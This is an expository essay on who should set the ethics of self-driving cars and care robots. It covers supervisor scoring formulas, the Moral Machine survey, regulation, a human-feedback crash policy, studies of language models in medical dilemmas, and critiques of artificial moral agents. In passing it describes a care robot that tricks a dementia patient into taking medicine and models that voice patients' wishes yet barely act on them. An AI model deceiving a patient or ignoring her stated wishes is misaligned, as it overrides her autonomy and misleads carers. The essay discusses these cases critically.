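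The questions were about what would happen next and why, not what should happen. The specialists volunteered their opinions about the right action, so the results don't show what all 18 would have chosen. Safety was a reason on both sides, since one specialist wanted to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another thought that a slow car would disrupt the traffic.

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strictly obeying the law would conflict with comfort, efficiency or environmental goals, the car should act pragmatically, as long as safety is fully maintained. Otherwise the car should follow the law by default, and any departure from it needs a good reason and firm limits.

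These guidelines are close to a rulebook that puts safety first, although the researchers also say the interviews show how hard it is to set a hierarchy in advance. The condition about safety is difficult to apply in the overtaking example. Road authorities often paint double lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead, so an empty lane may not be safe. In those places, the law against crossing the lines is evidence of danger as well as a competing value.

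### A supervisor that scores the car's driving

The Delft group turned the idea of tracking into software. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, describe a supervisor that watches the car and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each of three people. A score of 1 means that the car's behaviour fully satisfies that person's reasons. Once the car crosses a limit, the score falls:

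```
score = e^(−0.2 × excess)
```

The excess is the number of metres or seconds beyond the limit. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

| Person | Reason | Score stays at 1 while | Score falls below 0.7 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Obedience to lane rules | The car is on its own side of the road | It is about 1.8 metres over the line |
| Driver | Saving time | The car has spent less than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, or is further away | That time reaches about 11.8 seconds |
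| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car is more than 8 metres away | It comes within about 6.2 metres, or sooner if it has been close for more than 5 seconds |

The cyclist's score multiplies one score for distance by another for time. (The paper prints the distance formula with a reversed sign, which would raise her score as the car came closer. The group's next paper has it the right way round.)

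If any score falls below 0.7, the supervisor makes the route planner plan a new route. The planner normally puts a large penalty on areas that traffic rules prohibit, but when replanning, it can temporarily reduce that penalty, which makes the opposite lane available.

The team simulated one encounter with and without the supervisor. Without it, the car stayed behind the cyclist in stop-and-go motion and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, slightly earlier than the formula implies. The car then used the opposite lane to overtake and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores of the cyclist and the policymaker dipped while the car overtook and returned to 1 afterwards.

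The simulation shows that the trigger works, but it provides little evidence about whether the trigger improves the car's ethics. The driver's impatience set it off, and the remedy was to relax a traffic law. An engineer could get the same behaviour from a rule such as "after 12 seconds behind a cyclist, consider crossing the line". Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons or choose among new paths. Its thresholds also do not capture a driver's judgement about oncoming traffic or a hill that blocks the view.

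The formulas also give some odd results. A car that trailed 13 metres behind the cyclist for an hour would score a perfect 1 for all three people, because the driver's score counts only time spent within 12 metres. Passing the cyclist with a generous gap of two metres gives her a score of about 0.3, so the supervisor would flag nearly every overtaking manoeuvre while it was happening.

### Choosing among the new paths

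Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, add a way to choose. They average each person's score over the length of a path, multiply it by that person's weight and add up the results:

```
score of path = B × (w_1·S_1 + w_2·S_2 + w_3·S_3)
```

B is a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. It is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone altogether. But B depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same number. It therefore cannot change which path is chosen unless it reduces all the scores to zero.

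In the test, a cyclist rode at 5 km/h on a two-lane road seven metres wide, with no oncoming traffic. The car could stay behind her or pass with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind.

Surprisingly, the path with the least room for the cyclist best reflects everyone's reasons. Averaging over time may partly explain this, because a frightening second beside her has little effect on the average for a long manoeuvre. The Munich planner instead uses only the most dangerous moment. Suryana and colleagues stress that small changes in the weights can abruptly change the chosen path, but they do not say what the weights should be.

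### Who sets the order, limits and thresholds

The methods differ in what they ask of the car and of people.

| Method | What the car must know | What people must set |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints and costs | Which actions would break a constraint, and what the others would cost | Which duties are absolute, and the penalties for everything else |
| Strict order or rulebook | How badly each path would violate each rule | The order of the rules, and how small a violation can be ignored |
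| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Positions, speeds and who has priority | Response times and braking limits |
| Human-reasons supervision | Distances, time spent following and position in the lane | Whose reasons count, how to score them, the threshold for replanning and any weights |

RSS needs the fewest ethical decisions because it covers the least. It can also rule out dangerous paths before a rulebook or a weighted sum compares the rest.

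Censi and colleagues want safety and liability priorities to be set by national or global regulations, made after informed public debate, rather than by engineers. The Delft group based its distances and times on studies of cyclists and drivers. Such studies can show when a cyclist feels uncomfortable, but not how much discomfort justifies crossing a solid line.

People debating priorities in public could still miss the decisions that matter most. Nearly everyone would agree to put safety first, but in the example of the strict order, whether the car stayed behind the cyclist or squeezed past her depended on whether a risk of 10 in a million counted as zero. If regulators set the order but let the manufacturer set the threshold for ignoring a risk, the manufacturer would decide whether the car passes.

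## Whose moral judgement the machine should follow

Few writers on the subject think manufacturers alone should set the priorities of a self-driving car or a nursing robot. The usual alternatives are ethicists, the general public, the people who use the machines, and public authorities such as legislatures and regulators.

### Ethicists and the public

Ethicists are practised at noticing which features of a case matter and at checking a verdict against similar cases. Unlike carmakers, they also don't profit from car sales. Hospitals already ask clinical ethics committees for advice on hard cases, and the Andersons trained GenEth on an ethicist's verdicts.

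Ethicists' expertise is limited, since they disagree about theory and their training does not seem to remove ordinary biases. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers read trolley cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Ethicists also have no mandate to decide for others, so a cyclist who disagrees with one about how much risk she should bear has no obvious reason to defer.

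One argument for asking the public is that the people who will share roads and wards with these machines, such as cyclists, bear the risks. Experts also cannot learn through study alone how much delay a town would accept for safer streets. Researchers can consult people in small groups, as in the workshops that produce SLEEC rules, or in very large surveys.

### The Moral Machine

The largest survey is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories, as Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*. Edmond Awad and his colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018.

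Each visitor saw 13 imaginary accidents in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. For each accident, two pictures showed who would die if the car stayed on course and who would die if it swerved, and the visitor chose one. The software varied nine things: the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

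Because the software combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately:

```
effect of youth = share of young characters spared − share of old characters spared
```

When a young character's life was set against an old one's, visitors spared the young one about three times in four, a difference of 0.49 between the two proportions (0.745 − 0.255). The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. They slightly favoured women, the fit, and pedestrians over passengers.

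Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by their visitors' answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group, which included Japan and Indonesia. In a "Southern" group, which included much of Latin America, visitors favoured women and the young more strongly and put people before pets less strongly. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards people crossing illegally. Those from countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

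Some researchers wanted a machine to use people's answers to moral dilemmas directly. In a 2018 paper on voting-based ethics, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a model to each of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. For a new dilemma, their program predicts how all these people would vote and picks the winning option.

The most serious objection is that preferring an outcome does not justify it. If most visitors would run over a homeless man to save an executive, their preference gives the homeless man no reason to accept the result. The finding about inequality makes the problem worse, because a car that followed local opinion would give poor people the least protection in the countries where they are already worst off.

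The method also shaped the answers. Visitors had to choose a victim and could not ask the car to ignore age or status. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added that option in a 2020 study, most people chose it. Visitors also decided for themselves whether to take part, and many were young, educated men. The survey is therefore good evidence that opinions differ between countries, but weaker evidence that people anywhere want cars to discriminate.

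### The passenger's own choice

Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer, argued in 2014 that a car should follow its user's moral judgement, using a comparison with medicine. A doctor who makes a life-or-death choice for a competent patient without asking her treats her as a child. In Millar's view, an engineer does much the same by secretly deciding whether a car should kill its passenger to save someone else.

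Users may not want their own car to do what they consider most moral. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys in the United States and published them in 2016 as *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants wanted other people to buy cars that would make this sacrifice, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers.

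They were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying one was 21 with such a rule and 59 without regulation. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that put off so many buyers could cause more deaths than it prevented. However, these were stated intentions about a product almost nobody had used. A robotaxi passenger in 2026 does not buy the car, and may never ask how it would act in a crash.

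In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed giving passengers a dial. One end favours other people, the other favours the passengers, and the middle treats everyone alike. In its simplest form the dial sets a weight, k, between 0 and 1:

```
cost of a path = k × risk to passengers + (1 − k) × risk to others
```

Contissa and colleagues proposed the dial for unavoidable crashes, but it would also change ordinary driving. In the Munich planner's example, a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. The narrow gap gives the passengers a risk of 0.01 and the cyclist 0.09, while the wide gap gives each of them 0.06. The car takes the narrow gap whenever k is above 0.375, which includes the neutral setting of 0.5. The cyclist's chance of injury would therefore depend on the preference of whoever was in the car behind her. Millar's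 comparison with medicine fails here, because a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks her own life.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for one mandatory ethics setting for self-driving cars. They think that people who may choose their own setting will protect themselves, which leaves everyone less safe. Suppose that a million people each spend as much time walking as riding, and that 30 times a year a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. Cars that always protected the passenger would kill 90 people a year, compared with 30 if they minimised deaths.

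| Setting in every car | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed | Yearly risk for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 30 | 0 | 30 in a million |
| Protect the passenger | 0 | 90 | 90 in a million |

If all cars are set to minimise deaths, a person who switches hers to protect herself removes nearly all of her own risk and adds almost nothing to anyone else's. Everyone has the same reason to switch, but if they all do, everyone's risk triples. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that requires every car to minimise deaths gives each person an outcome she prefers and could not reach alone.

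Gogoll and Müller's appeal to self-interest works for people who walk as much as they ride. Somebody who goes everywhere by car and seldom crosses a road is safer if all cars protect their passengers, so the mandatory setting is not in her interest. The reason to impose it on her is fairness to children and others who walk because they have no car, and an appeal to self-interest cannot provide that reason.

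### What public authorities have decided

Legislatures and regulators can bind manufacturers, passengers and pedestrians at once, and voters can remove them. They can also protect minorities from the majority, which a survey cannot do.

Germany acted first, in 2017, when an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Chen and colleagues report that the rules put human life before property and bar crash software from relying on personal attributes. For unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule prohibits distinctions based on features such as age, sex and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. People involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice anyone uninvolved.

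The commission's ninth rule comes partly from German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have been using innocent passengers as a means of saving others. The rule's two statements about numbers are hard to reconcile. The rule permits a general policy of minimising expected injuries. But a planner that follows this policy will, in some crash, steer towards one person because two are standing elsewhere, and the rule appears to forbid that reasoning.

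In 2020, a group of experts advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, published 20 recommendations. The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash, and asked instead for risk to be distributed fairly in all driving. It did not propose copying the preferences that Bonnefon and his colleagues had measured. One recommendation is to redress inequalities in vulnerability, for example by having cars drive more cautiously around cyclists if cyclists are harmed out of proportion to their share of road use. Another is to consider when a car might justifiably break a traffic rule for safety.

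Binding law has adopted the ban on using personal features. A 2021 German act requires a self-driving vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and, when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, not to distinguish between people by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. They also forbid a vehicle to rank the lives of people outside it below those of people inside, so an ethical knob could not be set to favour passengers.

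| Choice in an unavoidable crash | Moral Machine visitors | Official rules |
|---|---|---|
| People or animals | People | People |
| More lives or fewer | More | Germany's commission allowed general programming to reduce injuries but no offsetting of victims |
| Young or old | Young | No distinction allowed |
| High or low status, fit or unfit, women or men | The first of each pair | No distinction allowed |
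| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, slightly | EU rules forbid ranking pedestrians lower |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Legally | The ban on personal features does not settle it |

The sharpest conflict concerns age. Saving the young before the old is one of the public's three strongest preferences, but it is illegal to program. The law seems right, because although most people would forgive an individual who saved a child before a pensioner, a state that ordered every car to do so would be telling its older citizens in advance that their lives count for less.

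These bans apply to unavoidable crashes, so they don't stop a car from slowing down near a school or specify how much room it should leave a cyclist.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead starts from ordinary driving. It requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Between June and September 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the principles do not yet bind any manufacturer in late 2026. Because the Act's standard is a level of safety, a fleet could meet that standard by making passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe, unless the statement adds something about fairness.

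### Training a car on people's comparisons

Engineers have to turn moral judgements into behaviour, whoever supplies them. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

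Mbrice, Ali and colleagues applied this to cars in *The Ethical Decision Head* (August 2026). Their component is meant to take over only when braking cannot prevent a collision. It then chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

They wrote 200 crash scenarios and turned each into a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carries and how many pedestrians stand in each direction. Two people with no training in ethical theory looked at pairs of manoeuvres and said which was more ethically appropriate. The reward model learned to give each manoeuvre a score that would predict these answers:

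```
P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
```

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that the raters will prefer A 73% of the time. A second network, the policy, chooses the action. Its training reward was 0.3 times a fixed safety reward plus 0.7 times the learned score, so the raters' opinions counted for more than twice as much as the built-in rules. Once trained, the policy takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability.

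The researchers judged the policy by a utilitarian standard that the raters never saw, under which the correct action is the one that hits the fewest pedestrians. After two million training steps, it was right in 42.5% of the test scenarios, or 17 out of 40. With the human feedback removed and the reward taken directly from the scenarios, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. (That cannot be a single score on the same 40 scenarios, since 36 right answers make 90% and 37 make 92.5%.)

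Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most lives, and that the policy faithfully learned human ethics as people practise it. Their own results suggest that it instead learned accidental patterns in the raters' answers, and elsewhere the paper describes the reward model as overfitting in this way. The policy never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios and no moral outlook favours right over left. A policy that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The standard also counts only pedestrians, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare them should usually have been marked correct.

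In a second version, labelled Kantian, the correct action was always to stay on course. The policy learned this reliably, but the researchers treat the result only as a check that their software worked, since a program that ignored its input would have done as well.

No car drove in this experiment, even in simulation, and two raters can't show what people in general would reward. But the results do show that a manoeuvre can be hard to predict from the judgements behind it. Someone who inspected the raters' answers and approved of every one could not have foreseen that the car would refuse to turn left.

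### What language models choose in medical dilemmas

A robot that uses a language model to interpret its rules or choose its actions inherits that model's moral tendencies. These come from the text the model was trained on and from later training, often with human feedback. Several studies published in 2026 examined these tendencies by giving models medical dilemmas.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, on cases in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. The models rated such a patient's responsibility for his behaviour at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, close to the 4.42 average among people in an earlier study. But 67.6% of the people gave the kidney to the patient who had not harmed himself, while models with extended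 reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and those without it 24.7%. Most of the models favoured a random choice.

The models were consistent. They rated it unfair to allocate a kidney by past behaviour (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people), and their written reasoning usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility before setting it aside. Many ethicists would agree with them. The practical danger is that staff who hear a robot blame the same person they would may wrongly assume they know what it will do. If two care-home residents fell at the same time, one because she ignored advice to use her walking frame, a robot built on such a model might say that she was responsible and still choose at random whom to help first.

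The evidence on consistency is mixed. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models about a woman with late-stage dementia who wakes each morning asking for her dead husband. Her child tells her that he is at the shops. The researchers described the case in three ways, all in the language of duty, and checked each model's answers for contradictions. They found contradictions in seven of nine pairs of answers (78%), their highest rate. The same test found none in two of their other three scenarios.

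The figure of 78% probably overstates the problem. Different answers need not conflict, because one version of the question is about whether it is right to lie and another is about whether it is right to tell the truth. In one example the researchers count as inconsistent, a model's first answer is that it depends on motives and consequences, and its second is that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, but many thoughtful people would give both answers.

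Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found much steadier behaviour in 12 larger models. They wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options, and put every case to every model ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Three of the models also answered reworded versions. Repeating the original question changed 3% of their choices, rewording it changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the ethical content changed 23%.

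The models' consistency is also a problem, because the 25 American doctors who answered the same questions disagreed widely. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, but every robot running the same model would apply the same priorities to every patient. Most models' priorities fell within the doctors' range, but four fell outside it, giving respect for the patient's wishes a weight of only 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. These estimated weights depend on how the researchers labelled each option. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the ranking of all four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, though the models furthest from the doctors mostly stayed furthest.

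A patient can also tell a model what she wants, and Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether this changes the model's recommendations. He added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two cases, and asked four models to rate how aggressive their recommended treatment was, from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time. On average, their ratings moved by 13% to 27% of the possible range, or roughly half a point to one point. With no stated wishes, however, the most and least aggressive models differed by 1.5 points. In these two cases, the hospital's choice of model made more difference than the patient's preferences. This is a pilot result, and a small shift may sometimes be correct, since a preference does not change which treatments work for a heart condition.

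Models' choices may also depend on who is making the decision. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases about rare diseases. The odds that OpenAI's GPT models would choose the option that respected autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. At those odds, a model that chose that option half the time for committees would choose it about 85% of the time for individuals. When one option promoted justice, usually by sharing resources equally, the 11 models picked it 57% to 70% of the time.

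Zhao and colleagues call this authority bias, but they compared different cases rather than changing only the decision-maker in a single case. Committees appeared mostly in cases about scarce resources. Of the 357 GPT responses to cases involving justice, 324 concerned committees and only six concerned individuals. The models may have been responding to the subject of the case rather than to who was deciding. A better test would present the same case of a refused tablet twice, once with the decision made by the patient and once with it made by the ward.

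All these studies asked for written answers, mostly between two fixed options, whereas a robot at a bedside can also wait or ask a question. They still bear on how a hospital should check such a robot. The hospital would have to test what the robot does as well as read its explanations, because a model that describes a patient's wishes perfectly may barely act on them. It would need to run these tests with its own instructions and its patients' typical requests, and repeat them whenever the supplier updates the model. It could also take some decisions away from the model, for example with a written rule that a competent patient's refusal stands until a nurse has spoken to her. That rule would apply whatever weight the model gives to autonomy.

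### Who decides in care

Self-driving vehicles put strangers at risk, so there is a strong case for common rules set by law. Many care decisions, by contrast, mainly affect one person, who is usually there to ask. Some philosophers have suggested a care robot that learns its user's values, such as how much privacy she would give up for safety, and applies them only to her.

Following the user's moral judgement requires knowing who the user is. Suppose a daughter buys a robot for her mother's flat and sets it to repeat every reminder five times and report each missed tablet to her phone. The daughter may be right that missing tablets is dangerous, but the tablets and the flat are her mother's. In most legal systems a competent adult may refuse treatment even when her family thinks she is being foolish, and the mother keeps that right even though her daughter bought the robot.

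The answer changes if the mother can no longer make the decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, carers must presume that an adult has capacity and must not treat an unwise choice as proof that she lacks it. If she does lack it, they must act in her best interests, taking account of her past wishes and the views of those close to her. A relative can decide for her only with legal authority, such as a power of attorney. Capacity can also vary with the decision and the time of day, so a robot cannot conclude that she lacks it just because her file records dementia.

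Nurses are better placed to judge this, since they can talk to the patient and have to answer for the result. But the doctors in Chandak and colleagues' study split on about half the cases, and nurses may well do the same, so a robot that defers to whoever is on duty could treat the same refusal differently from one day to the next. An institution can reduce that variation with a policy. It also has to settle questions that no single patient can, such as how to divide a robot's time between residents or how long the robot should wait before calling a busy nurse. But institutions have their own interests, and a care home that is short of staff may prefer a robot that persuades residents over one that fetches a nurse.

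Dividing these decisions by subject makes sense. The patient decides about her own treatment, a nurse or doctor judges whether she is able to, relatives report what she used to want, and the institution decides how residents share the robot. The robot then needs an up-to-date record of who has authority over what, including any power of attorney, and a person to call when the record does not cover the case.

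The woman who asks each morning for her dead husband is one of the hardest cases for this arrangement. She cannot weigh the choice herself. Her child may favour a comforting lie, a nurse may prefer to change the subject, and the home may have a policy of honesty. They need to agree on an answer before the robot is alone with her, because a robot that comforted her one day and told her the truth the next would make her grieve again and could contradict what her family had just said.

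## The case against giving machines explicit ethics

Critics of explicit machine ethics generally want people to keep making the moral decisions and engineers to make the machines safe. A care home, for example, could avoid deciding what a robot should tell a woman with dementia by never leaving the robot alone with her.

The best-known critics are van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions that go beyond safety and security, without a person's input at the time. This is roughly Moor's explicit ethical agent. They reject seven reasons for building such machines and say that anyone who wants to build them must give better reasons. Until then, they want a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills.

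*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects individual replies from machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons and Winfield, who often disagree with one another. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend explicit ethics for some machines but not all.

### Moral situations and moral roles

Some machine ethicists call moral robots inevitable because robots will work in hospitals, care homes and armies, where they can harm people. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz adds that almost any everyday decision can turn into a dilemma. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this reasoning would apply to far too many machines. Industrial robots have killed people, and an internet-connected kettle could leak data that a blackmailer uses, but nobody thinks a kettle needs moral reasoning.

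They also distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe with residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates from a caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. A life may depend on the estimate, but the human operator decides what to do.

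The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies that Corti is a poor counterexample because it only supports a person. He argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a human does it, giving the whole task to a machine also gives the machine a moral role. An automatic emergency service that decided on its own when to send an ambulance would have such a role even if nobody had programmed ethics into it. The Andersons say it is the need for machine ethics that is inevitable, since companies are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. Winfield agrees with the critics about inevitability but thought in 2019 that a moratorium was premature, because nobody had begun to develop explicit ethical agents commercially.

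The distinction works well for a robot that does nothing but report every refused tablet to a nurse. The situation is morally charged because the patient may become ill, but the nurse weighs the patient's wishes against the danger, so the robot needs no ethical principles.

Formosa and Ryan object that a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure the patient always takes her medicine, ignoring her right to refuse. They think the robot should weigh harm against autonomy, as the Andersons' robot does. But a robot could also respect her choice without weighing anything, by accepting every refusal and reporting it. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas thinks today's care robots can manage as implicit ethical agents, with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", though he expects more advanced robots to need moral reasoning.

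Reporting every refusal is harder when one night nurse looks after 40 residents and cannot come at once for each refused vitamin pill. If the robot decides which refusals can wait by comparing each patient's wishes with the harm of delay, it has taken over part of the nurse's moral role. A doctor could make that judgment instead by marking each medicine in advance as "tell the nurse now" or "tell her in the morning". The Andersons' robot also relied on a doctor's estimates of harm, so in this case the two designs are more alike than the dispute suggests.

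### Safe machines in restricted places

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that preventing harm, another reason given for building moral robots, doesn't require them. Engineers already prevent harm with safety features, such as guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors, or by limiting where people use a machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. If safety is the goal, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say, manufacturers should call the product a safe robot, because calling it moral could lead patients to believe that it cares about them.

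Fossa answers by imagining a patient who is very weak but thinks clearly and decides to stop eating and die. Her robot keeps feeding her safely, but this overrides her decision about her own life. The example shows that ethics involves more than safety, which the critics accept. It does not show that the robot has to reason about ethics, because designers could give it a fixed rule to stop feeding a competent patient who refuses food.

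Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case where safe design may not be enough:

- Somebody will come to harm unless the machine acts.
- Protecting one person means exposing another to danger.
- Safety conflicts with another value, such as autonomy.

Even then, they would let the machine decide only if handing the decision to a human would be too slow, inefficient or otherwise unsuitable. One of their examples is a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine for everyone. No guard or sensor can determine which patient should get it, but a hospital could write the order of priority in advance, as hospitals do for their human staff.

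Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, would combine the two approaches by having a robot use ethical reasoning to adapt to its user, but only within fixed safety limits. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed because he values independence. If the user is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks him out of the controls.

Another argument for moral robots is that robots can be so complex that their designers cannot predict what they will do. The Andersons make a similar argument, but about unforeseen situations rather than the robot's own behaviour. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where the robot works rather than give it moral competence. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, cannot predict its next move, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Robbins later called a similar idea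 "envelopment". For example, a dishwasher works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes might.

For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this could make people less safe overall, because human drivers, who are more dangerous, would do all the driving elsewhere. A car could also break down in front of another one inside the zone. Envelopment suits some hospital robots better than it suits cars. A hospital can confine a delivery robot to corridors and lifts, but it cannot separate a robot that washes patients from the patients themselves.

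Winfield also rejects the argument from complexity because, he says, every robot is somewhat unpredictable in an unpredictable world. He adds that explicit ethical agents would need tougher testing than other robots to be certified as safe.

### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists expect the public to trust robots more if the robots have ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people should trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. Trusting an algorithm requires openness about how it works, trusting designers requires a code of conduct, and trusting a process requires standards and certificates. They also think it is inconsistent to say that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and then expect people to trust the robots.

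The Andersons reply that their robots would earn trust by acting on a consistent principle that anyone can examine. Formosa and Ryan think ethics could raise or lower trust. A care robot that tricked a dementia patient into taking her medicine, for her own good, would be less trustworthy because of its ethics. Winfield points out that nobody has tested the claim in field trials. He thinks an older person may come to trust a robot that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?" and then does what it said it would. A robot with fixed rules could do this too, perhaps more easily.

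Machine ethicists also suggest that a moral robot could refuse to help with wrongdoing. The critics reply that misuse is often hard to recognise. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. In another, an older person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the defenders of machine ethics disagree about whether the robot should bring its owner the wine. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks it depends on the robot's job. A robot that only extends its owner's reach should bring it, while one that the owner has asked to look after her health should probably refuse, though perhaps not if she is dying and the wine comforts her. The Andersons would have the robot follow her doctor's instructions, which might include reporting heavy drinking. Formosa and Ryan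 say that a relative should usually bring the drink, out of respect for her choice.

This disagreement supports the critics' point that the right answer is unclear. But even if the robot is built without explicit ethics, someone still has to decide whether it brings the wine.

Winfield sees the risk of misuse as a reason not to give robots explicit ethics. He and Vanderelst made their ethical robot aggressive by changing less than a line of code. He thinks robots with explicit ethics are unusually vulnerable because all their ethical rules are in a few lines of code.

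### Better reasoning and better theories

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips suggested that robots could live as moral saints, which few humans manage. A machine would not get tired or favour friends. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that calling a machine morally better presupposes a known standard of moral truth. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, which proposes a design for artificial moral agents, concedes that no ethical theory is widely accepted. Emotions may also be necessary for good moral judgement, and people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them.

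Formosa and Ryan reply that the comparison does not depend on objective moral truths. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct, while a car's software may have time to take moral considerations into account. But the programmer, as Lin observed, has even more time and could install a fixed response.

On the loss of skill, Formosa and Ryan say people would still practise moral judgement with one another. This is reassuring about passengers in self-driving cars but less so about nurses. If robots dealt with most patients who refuse care, a new nurse might get little practice talking to them.

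The last reason given for building moral machines is that doing so would teach people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that emotion, circumstances and evolution shape people's moral judgments, so programming an ethical theory reveals little about human morality. Formosa and Ryan point to the Andersons' claim that their program found a principle in ethicists' verdicts that no one had stated before. Winfield values the research for scientific reasons but doubts that anyone should put such robots into service. His position is compatible with the critics' moratorium, which covers only commercial products.

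### What good care requires

Care ethics is a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships between people who depend on one another, rather than from duties or outcomes. In the political theorist Joan Tronto's version, the four elements of good care are attentiveness to what someone needs, responsibility for meeting the need, competence in meeting it, and attention to how the person responds.

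A nurse who is attentive in this sense might notice that the patient who refused her tablet has not touched her supper either, and has been quiet since her daughter left. Neither fact is on the Andersons' list of ten perceptions. Aristotle called the ability to see what a particular case requires "practical wisdom", and people gain it through experience. A robot with excellent principles could still lack this ability and fail to notice the facts it needs to apply them.

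Some theories of nursing treat the human relationship as indispensable. Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues (2021) describe one, Nursing as Caring, in *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care*. They also quote Virginia Henderson, an influential nursing theorist who wanted the nurse to "get inside the patient's skin", and they ask how a robot could do that.

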